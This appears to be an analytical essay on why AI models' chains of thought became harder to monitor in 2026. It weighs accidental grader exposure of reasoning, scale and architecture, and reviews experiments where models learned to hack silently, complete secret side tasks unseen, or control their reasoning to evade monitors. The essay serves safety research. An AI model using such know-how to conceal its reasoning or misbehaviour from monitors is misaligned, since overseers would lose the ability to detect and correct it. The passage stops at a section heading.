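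This affects which explanations the measured scores can support, not the scores themselves, because a model used as an unexposed control may turn out to have been exposed. Researchers can reanalyse a study when that happens if it published results for each model separately, but not if it published only an average for each company or size class.

Redwood had to revise a judgment about OpenAI. In its post on Anthropic's errors, it had applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of optimisation. The post discusses the update of 7 April, so OpenAI's disclosure in its May report came less than eight weeks later.

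Redwood praised OpenAI because its models, such as o3, seemed quite willing to describe an intention to misbehave, and because Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard on the problem. But o3 is older than the models OpenAI named, so its candid reasoning can't show whether graders read the reasoning of those later models.

### Anthropic's evidence on the effect

In April, Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, and it had several relevant tests.

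In SHADE-Arena, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret side task, and it succeeds if it completes the side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. Neither better prompts nor a version of the model trained to refuse less raised the rate.

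Other tests didn't show the same change. On a similar, unpublished test called Minimal-LinuxBench, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or slightly below Claude Opus, depending on the setting. When Anthropic gave models a password to protect over a long conversation, Opus 4.6 did best, and Mythos Preview did about as badly as Opus 4.5. Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. That is good evidence against a private code in its mathematical reasoning, but a model could pass this test and still leave things out of its written reasoning.

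Differences in capability confound the SHADE-Arena result, as they do the outside comparisons. Mythos Preview had far more exposed episodes than Opus 4.6, but it was also much more capable, which might have made it better at secret side tasks regardless of whether graders had read its reasoning. Anthropic has training records that outsiders lack, but those records alone aren't enough to separate the effect of exposure from that of capability.

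By August, Anthropic had apparently become more confident. Mowshowitz paraphrases it as believing that the leak had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, though it saw no evidence of greater unfaithfulness. Mowshowitz doesn't describe an experiment that would rule out the difference in capability as the cause. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 might help, because their shares of exposed episodes differ about fivefold and the models are presumably closer in other respects. But both could have inherited habits from the same older models.

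### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI went further in trying to measure the effect. Its staff shared a draft with Redwood Research and changed it in response to Redwood's most important criticisms. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the accidental grading is unlikely to have done substantial damage.

OpenAI first compared scores from a grader that could read the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, since reasoning that doesn't change a grader's scores can't put pressure on the model. Two graders with slightly different prompts will sometimes disagree even if neither reads the reasoning, so OpenAI used that disagreement as a baseline. The grader that could read the reasoning agreed with the others about as often as they agreed with one another.

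This rules out a large effect but not a small one, because the baseline is too coarse. Redwood suggests that graders with different prompts could plausibly disagree 3% of the time. If access to the reasoning changed the score in another 1% of cases, the change could be mistaken for the effect of a slightly different prompt. With more transcripts, OpenAI could measure each rate of disagreement more precisely, but it still wouldn't know how much disagreement to expect from different prompts alone.

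OpenAI then tracked the models' monitorability score, a metric from *Monitoring Monitorability*, across the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant. Redwood had no major objection to the metric. But an average over many evaluations can hide a narrow change, like the one Guan and colleagues produced by penalising three topics.

A steady score also doesn't show what would have happened without the accident. Ordinary reinforcement learning can raise monitorability, so a small loss from grading the reasoning could cancel a small gain from the rest of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI addressed this by repeating the training without giving graders access to the reasoning, and the monitorability score was unaffected. This is the strongest part of the investigation because the two versions have the same architecture and size, and presumably differ in little besides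 the graders' access.

OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version built to reason at length before it answers. The result for Instant offers some reassurance about Thinking, but the two were trained differently, and Thinking writes more reasoning that could influence a grader. The evidence on Thinking therefore rests on the grader comparison, the steady score and separate experiments on the amount of exposure.

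In those experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained models with graders that read the reasoning, then checked whether various properties of the reasoning changed. Various amounts of this training did not change them. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples to such graders than the training of any of the released models had. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It is less convinced about properties OpenAI didn't test, because training may change some properties much faster than others.

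Redwood estimates that the investigation removed 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It says that readers who assume the best about whatever OpenAI left out will find the post very reasonable, but those who assume that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade will find it "absolutely not convincing", because some of the reassurances rest on evidence that OpenAI didn't share.

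### The rare statement

Redwood's main worry is a change too narrow for any of these measurements to detect. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned having misaligned, power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored, and the grader gave a worse reward to only those trajectories. The model could then learn during training to stop mentioning the goals, without its reasoning changing in any other way.

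The grader comparison would miss this because the scores would differ in only one case in a thousand. The monitorability score would also miss it unless one of the evaluations happened to draw out the same kind of statement. A rerun could reveal it, but only if somebody searched both versions for such statements instead of comparing their average scores.

OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts to know that the models didn't make such statements. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the training suppressed such statements or other concerning ones.

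Even in this scenario, Redwood expects that a model that had stopped mentioning its goals would still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out, so a monitor might still catch the action. But the company would lose an early sign that the model had such goals. That loss would also matter for later models if they learned from this one's outputs.

### Why the amount of training matters

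Redwood multiplies the two shares in this scenario, 1.5% of trajectories and 0.1% of those, and gives the result as 1.5e-4 (0.015%). The correct product is 1.5e-5 (0.0015%). Redwood's figure matches a different case in one of its footnotes, where access to the reasoning changes 1% of the affected grader's scores.

OpenAI hasn't published how much reinforcement learning it used, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood supposes the run might have had ten trillion tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes). The results below for the two cases are based on that guess.

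| Case | Share of the affected grader's scores that change | Share of all training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare statement | 0.1% | 0.0015% | 150 million |
| Undetected disagreement | 1% | 0.015% | 1.5 billion |

The slip matters because Redwood argues that, even scaled down by 1.5e-4, the training might exceed the amount in almost any study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. A hypothetical academic experiment with 200 training steps, 128 attempts per step and 5,000 tokens per attempt would use 128 million tokens. Redwood's printed fraction gives nearly twelve times as much, while the corrected one gives only slightly more. The argument still works for the undetected disagreement, but for the rare statement it is ten times weaker than it appears from the printed fraction.

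The rare statement could still be a problem. If an average trajectory had 10,000 tokens, the run would contain a billion trajectories. The affected grader would have scored 15 million of them and penalised the statement 15,000 times. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether 15,000 penalties would be enough to remove it. Its rarity would slow its removal, since the grader can penalise the statement only when the model writes it, but nothing in the scenario rewards the model for continuing to mention its goals.

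OpenAI's dose experiments partly make up for the missing total. OpenAI reported that nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model, which gives outsiders a comparison without revealing the size of its training runs. But the comparison helps only with the properties those experiments measured. To use other groups' experiments as a guide, such as those on small open-weight models, a researcher would need the actual number of affected samples and the size of the effect on reward.

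To help with the second of these, Redwood asked for the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward over training. The spread of those differences would be worth publishing too. With an algorithm like DeepSeek's, which compares each attempt with others at the same task, a grader that added half a point to every transcript would change the average difference without putting any pressure on the reasoning. A grader that added a point to some transcripts and took one from others could change what the model learned to write even if the average difference stayed at zero.

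## Is the decline in monitorability seen in 2026 due to scale or architecture?

By December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all reported that the newest AI models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. The usual explanations are that the models are bigger and better trained, or that at least one of them has a new architecture. Either may be right, but most of the evidence comes from comparing successive models, and developers may also have changed what graders could read or reward from one model to the next.

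### The trend in the UK's tests

Taylor and colleagues used AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

No-CoT capability rose steeply. AISI gave models maths problems to answer without written working, and expressed each problem's difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take such a student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had previously tested got beyond about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates.

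CoT controllability also rose. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to tests with explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that the report has no data on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

These results are good evidence of a trend, because AISI ran the tests itself instead of collecting scores from different studies, but they are much weaker evidence of its cause. Each new model differs from the last in size, data, architecture, reinforcement learning and perhaps exposure, and the report's abstract doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Google DeepMind's finding that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its earlier models makes it less likely that an accident at one company explains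 the whole trend. However, companies can change their training in similar ways at around the same time.

### GPT-6 Astra and its architecture

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controlled its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could encode hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

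*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes controllability figures from Astra's system card. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Comparing similar lengths is sensible because a model has more chances to break a rule in a longer text. But the comparison may understate the difference, since Astra needs fewer words for the same problem and a thousand tokens of its reasoning probably cover more work.

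Two days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends information through some of its layers more than once before producing each word. If a model had 100 layers and repeated 50 of them once, it could carry out up to 150 dependent steps between one word and the next. It could therefore do more computation without writing anything down, regardless of what its graders had read during training.

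The first reactions assumed a far more radical change than OpenAI has described. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company believed the drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from architectural changes or direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

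Like OpenAI's earlier assurance about GPT-5, that statement doesn't rule out accidental exposure or spillover. Pachocki's own explanation leaves room for spillover, because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which Pachocki described as "blurring the boundary we aim to preserve". If a grader scores a message that a model wrote partway through its reasoning, the training may well affect the reasoning before and after it. OpenAI's belief about Astra could also change, since it discovered its accidental grading of several GPT-5 models only when it searched past training runs.

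The controllability score rose more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol, then nearly fourfold from Sol to Astra. If Astra was OpenAI's first model to use recurrent depth, the new architecture can't explain the earlier rise.

According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, most of the drop in monitorability on OpenAI's tests came from those involving destructive actions, secret side tasks and health questions, while some other scores stayed almost perfect. The commentary suggests that Astra reveals less where its reasoning could count against it. A more intelligent model might learn to do that without any grader reading its reasoning. But a grader that penalised a few sensitive topics could produce the same pattern, since Guan and colleagues found that a narrow penalty affected only one of 13 evaluations. The pattern therefore doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

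### Changing only the scale

Unlike outsiders, a developer can train models that differ in only one respect. For *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied a hundredfold, then gave every model reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks.

Larger models were expected to be less monitorable than smaller models of equal capability. They do more computation for each word, so they can do more of their reasoning inside the network. But small models may use a chain of thought less effectively, which could make it less informative. For a fair comparison, the researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at settings where the models had the same average success on three capability benchmarks.

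OpenAI reports that a small model reasoning at length could nearly match the capability of a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The small model used more computation to do this, and OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax.

In the regression from earlier, exposure biases the estimated effect of scale by $\gamma\delta$, where $\delta$ is the slope of exposure on scale. If graders had the same access to every model's reasoning in this experiment, $\delta$ is zero and the bias disappears, even though nobody knows $\gamma$. This is a big advantage over comparing models from different companies.

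OpenAI's announcement doesn't state what the graders could read, so outsiders have to assume that graders had equal access to each model's reasoning. This assumption is reasonable because a program can score most maths and coding tasks from the answer alone, and any accident in the shared training set-up would probably have affected all the models. However, equal exposure could still have had unequal effects. If larger models learn more quickly what a grader penalizes, the grader would be responsible for some of the apparent effect of scale.

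Chance is a bigger worry, because the researchers trained each model only once and the medium-sized one fell well off the trend. Without repeated runs, they can't tell how much two models of the same size would have differed.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of having more parameters from the effect of having a deeper network, because the larger models had both more layers and wider ones. Extra layers allow more unwritten steps in a row, much as recurrent depth does. The results don't show that a large model's reasoning is less informative at a given length, either. A large model needs less reasoning effort to match a small one's capability, so a monitor probably has less to read, and OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. These distinctions don't matter to a developer choosing which size to deploy.

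### OpenAI's study of the whole life of a model

In November 2026, the OpenAI team that included Pachocki reported that better text prediction by the base model and some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability. The team concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

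The study's summary doesn't specify what graders could read when the compared models were trained, or whether this was the same for all of them. This probably matters little for the findings about no-CoT capability, but it matters a lot for those about controllability, because a model can learn habits from its graders during reinforcement learning and pass them on to newer models through the data it generates.

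In March, OpenAI and its university partners found that controllability fell as a small OLMo model underwent reinforcement learning on maths problems. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, and the commentary on Astra adds that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during training. These findings are consistent if the effect depends on the tasks and the graders. Rewarding a model only for correct maths answers does not reward it for following instructions about how to write. Training it to work with users, follow their instructions and report on its progress might, particularly where graders score text that is mixed in with the reasoning. The amount of reinforcement learning would then be a poor predictor of its effect on controllability, and a plot of controllability against training compute would partly reflect a change in graders.

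The effects of training on model-generated data are also hard to interpret. If controllability rises after a company trains a new model on an older one's transcripts, the new model may have picked up a habit that a grader rewarded in the older model, or the transcripts may contain many examples of careful obedience. To tell these apart, the company would have to train two copies of the new model on transcripts from two older models that differed only in whether a grader had seen their reasoning during training.

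The claim that controllability rises with intelligence is therefore much less well supported than the claim that no-CoT capability rises with it. Both appear in the same summary, so a reader could easily give them equal weight.

### Does no-CoT capability escape the problem?

Exposure should mainly affect what a model tends to write. In a no-CoT test, the model writes only its answer, so a habit of leaving things out of the reasoning can't affect its score. A grader that penalised admissions of cheating might make a model less frank, but this alone wouldn't enable it to solve a hard maths problem without writing out the steps. To explain the whole gap in AISI's results, exposure would have to enable a model to solve problems nearly seven times as difficult without written reasoning. No published experiment has shown an effect close to that size.

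The protection isn't complete. If a grader penalised so much of a model's writing that it learned to write very little, the model would get practice at answering without writing out its reasoning. A length penalty could have the same effect without any grader reading the text. Some of Astra's no-CoT capability might come from such training, especially since Astra uses fewer words than its predecessor, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

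The test also depends on the model obeying an instruction not to reason, which is itself a matter of control. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* set the reasoning effort to low, told the model to answer from recall, and confirmed that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 samples. This deals with the problem for Astra. In a comparison that includes models less likely to follow the instruction, a low score could mean either that a model can't solve the problems without writing out its reasoning or that it writes out its reasoning despite being told not to.

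The team ran Astra on 37 benchmarks covering subjects such as maths, programming, puzzles and language. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. This was difficult because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection had too few long tasks to show where Astra would start to fail. The estimate depends heavily on how the team handled these problems.

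| Treatment of the 31 short-answer benchmarks | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use them as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra fails them all | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the benchmarks on which Astra's score barely varies | 9 minutes |

The team estimated Astra's horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, and thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail every long task, and preferred to conclude only that the horizon, if it has one, is probably longer than 8 minutes. This seems fair. A single figure also obscures large differences between benchmarks. Where the team could make a usable estimate, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for one type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task.

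Astra's raw scores, which don't depend on hypothetical tasks, are clearly better than GPT-5.5's. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition maths, from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning, and from 63% to 100% on questions that require a chain of lookups. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI says graders couldn't read GPT-5.5's reasoning. Even if they could read Astra's, that exposure would be unlikely to explain why Astra got better at chains of lookups.

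Contamination is a more serious rival explanation. If Astra's training data contained the test problems, Astra could have reproduced memorised answers instead of working them out. AISI warned of this when, after limited testing, it contributed an earlier estimate of 30 minutes to the system card. Memorisation could plausibly inflate a score on maths problems. It is less likely to explain gains across so many kinds of task, though some of those benchmarks may have leaked too.

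### What perplexity adds

Researchers can also look for the source of no-CoT capability before reinforcement learning begins. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token before seeing it, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If better training raises that probability to one in six, its perplexity falls to 6. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers can compare perplexity between models only if the models predict the same text and the comparison accounts for differences in how they split it into tokens.

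draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. OpenAI has published this relationship for its own models, and draganover asks the other leading companies to do the same.

Undisclosed exposure is unusually unlikely to bias this evidence. A developer can measure a base model's perplexity before any grader scores the finished model's reasoning, so the grading can't affect the measurement. The remaining bias is the product of $\delta$ and $\gamma$. $\delta$ could be large, because the companies with the best base models might expose reasoning more often. But $\gamma$ is probably small, because exposure should have little effect on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. For hint tests, we can't assume that either number is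 small.

The correlation doesn't show that size is responsible. A developer can lower perplexity by adding parameters, training on more text, choosing better text or improving the architecture. A small model trained on excellent data could have lower perplexity than a large one trained on poor data, and by draganover's argument the small model would then have more no-CoT capability. Newer models also tend to have both lower perplexity and more reinforcement learning, so part of the correlation could come from the reinforcement learning. The finding supports a claim about better pretraining, which is broader than a claim about scale.

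Astra also seems to have improved by more than past trends would predict. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* came after a forecast by the same team, based on data up to April 2026, that no-CoT time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The commentary on Astra estimates that general progress alone would have taken the model to between 5 and 9 minutes. Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate to explain the rest. draganover notes that looped transformers can raise no-CoT capability beyond what perplexity would predict, and Astra improved a great deal on tasks that need many sequential steps, where extra depth should help.

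But those gains don't show that the architecture caused them. Better pretraining could also teach a model to do more reasoning steps without writing them out, and contamination could have inflated some scores. If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, the loop may have contributed only modestly. OpenAI could settle this by training two models that differ only in the loop and publishing both scores. Its November finding that "some architectural changes" raise no-CoT capability suggests that it has made similar comparisons, but its summary doesn't name the changes or give their share of Astra's gains.

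### From capability to monitorability

Even a secure finding about no-CoT capability doesn't explain the whole decline in monitorability, because a model may still write out its reasoning by habit when it no longer needs to. As no-CoT capability rises, monitoring depends more on that habit, which is what exposure is most likely to change. Better pretraining and exposure could therefore worsen each other's effects on monitorability. A grader that discourages candour might do little harm to monitoring while a model still has to write out its plans, but much more once the model can plan without writing.

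Suppose a monitor has to catch a model cheating on 100 tasks. An older model needs to write out the cheating on 80 of them and mentions it by habit on the other 20. If a grader removes the habit, the monitor can still catch 80 cases. A newer model needs to write out the cheating on only 30, so without the habit the monitor can catch only 30. If only the newer model's reasoning was exposed to graders, an outsider would see a fall from 100 to 30. In this example, better pretraining alone would have caused no fall, and exposure alone would have caused a fall of only 20.

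The claims about scale and architecture therefore differ considerably in how well the evidence supports them.

| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can do much more without written reasoning than GPT-5.5 | Strong | A precise time horizon, and a check for contamination |
| Better pretraining raises no-CoT capability | Good | How much comes from size, data and architecture |
| At similar capability, a small model reasoning at length is easier to monitor than a large one reasoning briefly | Moderate | Repeated training runs, and confirmation that graders had equal access |
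| Some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability | Moderate, with a clear mechanism | Which changes, and by how much |
| Recurrent depth caused much of Astra's loss of monitorability | Weak, and OpenAI disputes it | The same model trained with and without the loop |
| Greater scale or intelligence caused the rise in controllability | Weak | What graders read and rewarded in each model, and where the model-generated data came from |
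| Scale and architecture explain most of the 2026 decline in monitorability | Not established | All of the above, for models from more than one company |

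## What can controlled experiments on open-weight models show, and where do they stop?

Training a model twice and changing one thing between the runs could provide much of the missing evidence about Astra. Only OpenAI can do this with Astra, but outsiders can do it with an open-weight model. They can download a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) and train several copies identically, except that a grader reads the reasoning of only some copies.

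### The ideal experiment

In the ideal experiment, every copy of the model starts from the same checkpoint, attempts the same tasks, and earns the same reward for correct answers from a program that receives only the answer. Some copies have no other grader. The rest also have a language-model judge that lowers the reward when it finds an admission of cheating. The judge receives only the output for half of these copies and the full transcript for the other half. The researcher decides which copies get which judge, so exposure can't vary with a developer's budget or policies.

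The researcher then repeats everything with a larger model from the same family. The monitorability scores below are invented.

| | Program only | Judge reads the output | Judge reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80 | 74 | 62 |
| Large model | 78 | 70 | 48 |

Each comparison between cells estimates a different effect.

| Comparison | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the output, minus program only | −6 (small), −8 (large) | Spillover from penalising the output |
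| Judge reads everything, minus judge reads the output | −12 (small), −22 (large) | The effect of exposure to this judge |
| Large minus small, program only | −2 | The effect of size when there is no judge |
| Exposure effect in the large model, minus that in the small one | −10 | Whether exposure does more harm in larger models |

An outsider comparing only the small model with no judge and the large model with the fully informed judge would see a 32-point drop and might attribute it to model size. With all six cells, the researcher can see that size alone would have produced a 2-point drop.

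The comparison between sizes is the less secure part of the design, because the researcher has to trust that the developer trained the small and large models in the same way. The effect of exposure doesn't depend on this, because the researcher measures it within each size, using copies of one checkpoint that start out identical.

The researcher can vary the amount of exposure by having the judge score 1%, 10% or all of the episodes, and by testing each copy several times during training. A judge that receives the reasoning but is told to score only the answer would also be worth including, because it would resemble the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI much more closely than a deliberate penalty does.

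Each arm needs several runs, because models trained the same way can still differ. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, five runs of the same recovery training on a small coding model gave an average monitor recall of 37.4%, with a standard error of 7.2 points. That implies a standard deviation between runs of about 16 points. Two runs with the same treatment would typically differ by about 20 points, so a researcher with one run per arm could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of exposure. Even with five runs per arm, a 20-point effect would be barely detectable.

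The whole design takes 70 training runs, which is probably why nobody has published it in full. Five runs of each combination of two model sizes, three doses and two judges make 60, and the arms without a judge add 10.

#### Choosing what to count

Even with random assignment, the hint test's faithfulness score can fall when the model leaves no more hints unmentioned than before, because the score is the share of followed hints that the model mentions. Suppose the unexposed copy follows 100 hints and mentions 60 of them. The judge penalises open use of hints, so the exposed copy stops using 40 of the hints it would have mentioned. It then follows 60 hints and mentions 20. Its score is 33% rather than 60%, although both copies leave 40 hints unmentioned.

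The score changed because the training changed which answers count. Xiong and colleagues likewise skip any question on which the hint has no effect, so their scores for two stages of training may cover different questions. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting the number of silent cases per hundred questions. For the small coding model, the monitor missed cheating in about 85 of every 100 attempts before the recovery training and about 17 afterwards. The increase in recall reflects only part of that improvement.

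### The nearest existing experiments

Google DeepMind has come closest to isolating exposure, though with a model of its own. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the result from the company's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's visible thoughts. During the run, signs of reward hacking (earning reward without properly doing the task) increased by a relative 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed the visibility, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

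If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. This is fairly strong evidence that the pressure taught the model to hack silently. However, Google analysed an existing run instead of designing an experiment, and "comparable" may not mean identical. With only one run on each side, chance could also account for some of the difference.

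Baker and colleagues' coding experiment compared a copy of the model trained without a monitor to a copy trained under pressure from a monitor that read its reasoning. The comparison shows how the monitor affected the model, but the experiment included no arm in which the same monitor judged only the output.

In *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), MacDermott and colleagues tested more kinds of incentive, including length penalties and KL regularisation, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting version. They also rewarded models for reasoning that helped a monitor, but according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* the gains were limited and inconsistent. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no verdict gives a model little guidance on how to change its reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) had more success with three training methods, including reinforcement learning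 with a monitor-based reward. Monitorability generally rose across several open-weight models, but the size of the gain depended on the method, the model and the monitor.

#### Lowering monitorability and raising it again

*Monitorability Is Trainable* lowered monitorability in three ways (a length penalty, pressure from a monitor, and invented documents about monitoring) and then raised it again with one reward for informative reasoning, which tests the cause in both directions. It also includes a control that outsiders can't run when they only compare finished models. The recovery training made the small coding model write more, so the researchers trained other copies simply to write more. The average length of the reasoning was almost the same (233 tokens against 237), but the monitor caught only 3.9% of these copies' cheating, so length explains little of the improvement.

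The experiment is less informative about how much damage training against a monitor usually does. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to evade a monitor on simple Python tasks, then chose a checkpoint that often cheated and hid it. That choice makes sense for testing a repair, but it means the monitor's 1.4% recall can't be used to estimate the average effect of such training.

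The length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B provides a small dose-response curve in the combined rating of completeness and readability, which runs from 0 to 4.

| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

On all three tests, the second hundred steps did a little under 80% as much damage as the first hundred. The consistency is striking, but all the figures come from one series of compressed checkpoints, because the researchers repeated the recovery training and not the compression.

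#### Changing only the training data

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, varying the training data. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format, and never penalised the reasoning. The figures are the best average g-mean² score each model reached during training.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek's 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
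| Maths, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four kinds | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Maths, code and science, then instruction-following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following data raised the peak score by about 0.08 to 0.15, depending on the model and on when the researchers added it. The last row also used 1,200 training steps instead of 800, which may explain part of the gain. The paper reports no repeated runs, and using each run's peak score favours runs whose scores fluctuate a lot.

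Problem difficulty mattered even more. The smaller model's score on maths questions reached 0.41 after training on maths problems of mixed difficulty, but only 0.06 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model found too few correct solutions to learn consistent habits of reasoning. No grader penalised candid reasoning, but an outsider comparing the two models might easily suspect that one had.

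#### Following one model through its training

The OLMo-3-7B checkpoints in the CoT-Control study are a series from one model, as Anthropic's snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were, so earlier exposure can't explain why controllability fell more than tenfold during the maths training. But the study had no arm with a judge, so the series shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, not of exposure. Some of the fall may also come from longer reasoning.

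### What these results establish

Together, the experiments show that some kinds of pressure on reasoning can make a model conceal what it is doing, while other kinds can make it more open. They show the direction of the effect for particular rewards and, for compression, part of a dose-response curve. They can also show that a proposed explanation is possible, as the OLMo result does for the guess that more reinforcement learning lowered Claude's controllability.

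In these experiments, a positive result is more useful than a negative one, because one clear case is enough to show that exposure can have an effect. If a small experiment shows no effect, the dose of exposure may have been too low, the test may have measured the wrong behaviour, or there may have been too few runs. A negative result can put an upper limit on the effect, but only for similar models and doses.

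Experiments can also directly measure how much a model learns from a grader's preferences, such as the one Chua and Evans found in GPT-4o for responses that didn't mention a cue, by training one copy of the model with such a grader and one without. The size of the effect depends on the rest of the reward.

### Why the results may not transfer to commercial models

#### Amount of training

Commercial developers use far more reinforcement learning than these experiments do. Xiong and colleagues trained for 800 steps on batches of 128 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem and at most 4,096 tokens per attempt, or at most 6.7 billion tokens in total. Redwood Research guessed that an OpenAI run used ten trillion, about 1,500 times as many. If that guess is right, the 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories that OpenAI accidentally exposed contained about 150 billion tokens. A run as long as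 Xiong and colleagues', with every attempt exposed, would supply less than a twentieth as much exposed text.

Extrapolating the curve is risky even for the compression experiment. If each further hundred steps did as much damage as the second hundred, the science score would be about 2.4 after 1,000 steps, a loss of more than a third of the original score. If the damage kept shrinking at the rate seen so far, the score would be about 3.1, a loss of less than a fifth. Two hundred steps aren't enough to tell which forecast is better.

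More ordinary reinforcement learning may also make a model's candour harder to remove, though nobody has tested this. OpenAI suggests that such training teaches a model that its chain of thought is a private space where it can think anything without punishment. A heavily trained model might therefore need more pressure before it became less candid.

#### Capability

Small models could exaggerate spillover if they barely distinguish their reasoning from their output. They could also understate the effect of exposure, because a model that needs to write out more of its reasoning may not cheat often enough without revealing it there for the reward to reinforce that behavior.

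Results don't even transfer reliably between the two small models in Xiong and colleagues' study. Training only on instruction-following gave Qwen3-4B a higher peak score than training on maths, code and science, but gave DeepSeek's model a lower one. The two models differ in size, base model and warm start, so the study can't show which of these differences caused the reversal.

#### Narrow tasks

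Most of these experiments use problems that a program can mark, while commercial models also learn to browse, write, use tools and work for hours on one project. Effects can differ even between much more similar tasks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* used science questions to train the heavily compressed model to recover its lost score. The model regained 56.3% of the loss on similar science questions but only 23.6% on competition maths. Xiong and colleagues found that science training made Qwen3-4B considerably less monitorable on code questions and on a test in which models conceal their abilities.

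An effect may also change direction. An outsider relying on the OLMo result could have predicted that reinforcement learning at OpenAI would lower controllability, but the team that included Pachocki found that such training can raise it.

#### Different properties, different doses

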